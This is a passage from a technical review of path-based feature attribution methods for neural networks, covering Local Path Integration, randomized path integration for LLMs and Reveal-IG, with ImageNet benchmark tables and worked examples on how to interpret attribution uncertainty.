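In practice, the method groups all training images by the model's output, using nine clusters for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. It divides each cluster into subclusters and takes the image nearest the centre of each subcluster as a possible baseline. For a new image, it finds the matching cluster and draws baselines from it, giving more weight to larger subclusters. With so few clusters for 1,000 classes, two images in the same cluster will rarely share a linear region, so the theoretical argument applies only loosely.

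On the ImageNet validation images, with 20 gradients per image for each path method, the results were:

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
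| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

Local Path Integration beats the other path methods in every column, but its lead over the runner-up is sometimes only 0.002 or 0.003, and the table has no margins of error. The plain gradient has a much better deletion score on ResNet-34. IG's insertion score on VGG-16 is 0.425, compared with 0.096 in the SPI experiments, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

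Local baselines also change what the attributions explain. If the baselines for a photograph of a dog are mostly photographs of other dogs, the attributions explain why this photograph scores higher or lower than those, and features that all the dogs share may receive little credit. A narrow spread of attributions across such baselines shows only that the attributions are consistent for that comparison.

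### Random paths in language models

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024) apply random paths to language models in *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*. Their paths run through the model's attention scores, which control how much each token draws on the others, and start from random baselines made by adding Gaussian noise. Each random baseline yields a candidate attribution map, and the method selects the one that scores best on the metric in use. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on four datasets and five metrics, with models including Llama 2 and Mistral.

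Selecting the highest-scoring map avoids blending incompatible explanations, but it makes the score hard to interpret. The best of ten equally good maps with normally distributed scores will, on average, score 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by luck alone. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of attempts. Unlike the selected map alone, the range of candidate maps would show how much the explanation depends on the random draw.

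### Reveal-IG

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG (June 2026), follows a path through probability distributions instead of individual inputs. For images, each colour value starts as a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which roughly matches the distribution in normalised photographs. The mean then moves to the actual value while the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25. Reveal-IG attributes the change in the model's expected output to the features, and each feature's attribution includes the effects of changes in both its mean and its standard deviation.

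For F = x² at x = 1, the expected output is the squared mean plus the variance, which rises from 0 + 1 = 1 to 1 + 0.0625 = 1.0625. The shift in the mean contributes 1 and the shrinking variance contributes −0.9375, so the attribution is 0.0625. IG from a baseline of 0 gives 1. Completeness therefore holds for the expected output but not for the output at the actual input.

Using distributions does not determine how interacting features should share credit. For x₁x₂ with independent distributions, the expected output is the product of the two means. As before, the attributions are (½, ½) if both features are revealed together and (0, 1) if x₁ is revealed first. Murphy and Shrestha studied a related effect by splitting each feature's reveal into k steps and averaging over all orders. With k = 1, this is SHAP. Two features then have two possible orders, compared with six when k = 2. As k grew,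 the attributions for several test functions moved from those of SHAP towards those of Reveal-IG, much as SPI moves from Shapley values to IG.

The distributions do reduce the influence of isolated features of the model's surface. In one test, Murphy and Shrestha moved a small bump in a function around a circle, always far from the input. IG's attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input. Reveal-IG's changed less, because its early steps average over a wide area.

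The table shows ResNet-50 results from the ImageNet test that also covered IDG. The first two columns give the insertion score minus the deletion score, with pixels ranked either by the size of their attribution or by positive attribution only. Sensitivity-n, the earlier test of attribution sizes, is a correlation.

| Method | Ranked by size | Ranked by positive attribution | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
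| IG | 0.080 ± 0.006 | 0.076 ± 0.005 | 0.020 ± 0.004 |
| Expected gradients | 0.085 ± 0.006 | 0.086 ± 0.005 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 ± 0.007 | 0.104 ± 0.005 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| BlurIG | 0.199 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.004 | 0.003 ± 0.004 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 ± 0.008 | 0.234 ± 0.009 | 0.080 ± 0.004 |

Reveal-IG is clearly better at distinguishing evidence for the class from evidence against it, although its correlation of 0.08 is still very low. The gain depends on stopping while some noise remains. With a final standard deviation of 1/256 instead of 0.25, the three scores fell to 0.104, 0.124 and 0.035. Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165 for IG. On tabular data, the results were more mixed. KernelSHAP did better on some measures, but Reveal-IG's attributions were more stable than those of IG and expected gradients on all three datasets.

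### What an interval means

The margins in the Reveal-IG table are 95 percent confidence intervals for average scores over test images. They indicate how precisely the experiment ranks the methods, but nothing about how reliable the attributions are for any one image. An interval on an attribution itself can mean several things, depending on what one redraws:

| What varies | What a wide spread indicates |
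|---|---|
| The order in which features move (SPI) | Features interact, so the credit depends on the order |
| The baseline, with a full integral for each | The answer depends on what one compares the input with |
| The baseline and the position on the line (expected gradients, Local Path Integration) | Either the baselines disagree or the gradient varies along the lines |
| The noise samples at each step (Reveal-IG) | The calculation used too few samples |

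Other intervals measure different kinds of uncertainty. Sampling baselines on one line changes only where the integral starts. QUCE's error bars reflect how well an autoencoder reconstructs the endpoint, and comparing transport flows across seeds measures how much the generators differ.

For SPI and for methods that average over baselines, the spread of the attributions is also different from the standard error of their mean. With 100 one-feature-at-a-time paths for x₁x₂, the attributions to x₁ have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and their mean has a standard error of 0.05. A 95 percent interval for the mean therefore runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, although every path gives either 0 or 1. With 10,000 paths the interval shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.51, but the standard deviation across paths is still about 0.5.

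Averaging over paths can make an influential feature look irrelevant. Let F = x₁(x₂ − x₃), with all three features going from 0 to 1. If the features change in the order x₂, x₁, x₃, the attribution to x₁ is 1. If the order is x₃, x₁, x₂, it is −1, and in the other four orders it is 0. The Shapley value and IG attribution of x₁ are therefore both 0, as they would be for a feature that the model ignores. The standard deviation across the six orders is 0.58, whereas for an ignored feature it would be 0.

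Separate intervals for each feature also don't show how the attributions vary together. In the x₁x₂ example, both intervals run from 0 to 1, but (1, 1) is impossible because completeness makes the attributions sum to 1 on every path. With two features, completeness fixes the sum, so the difference A₁ − A₂ determines both attributions. Murphy and Shrestha plot this difference in their tests. With more features, one could report covariances or show a few of the most dissimilar maps.

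An attribution can have zero spread across paths and still be uncertain. A black pixel never changes on a monotone path from a black baseline, so its attribution is exactly 0 on every SPI path, even if the pixel belongs to the object that the model recognised. Varying the baseline would reveal this uncertainty, but sampling more paths from black would not.
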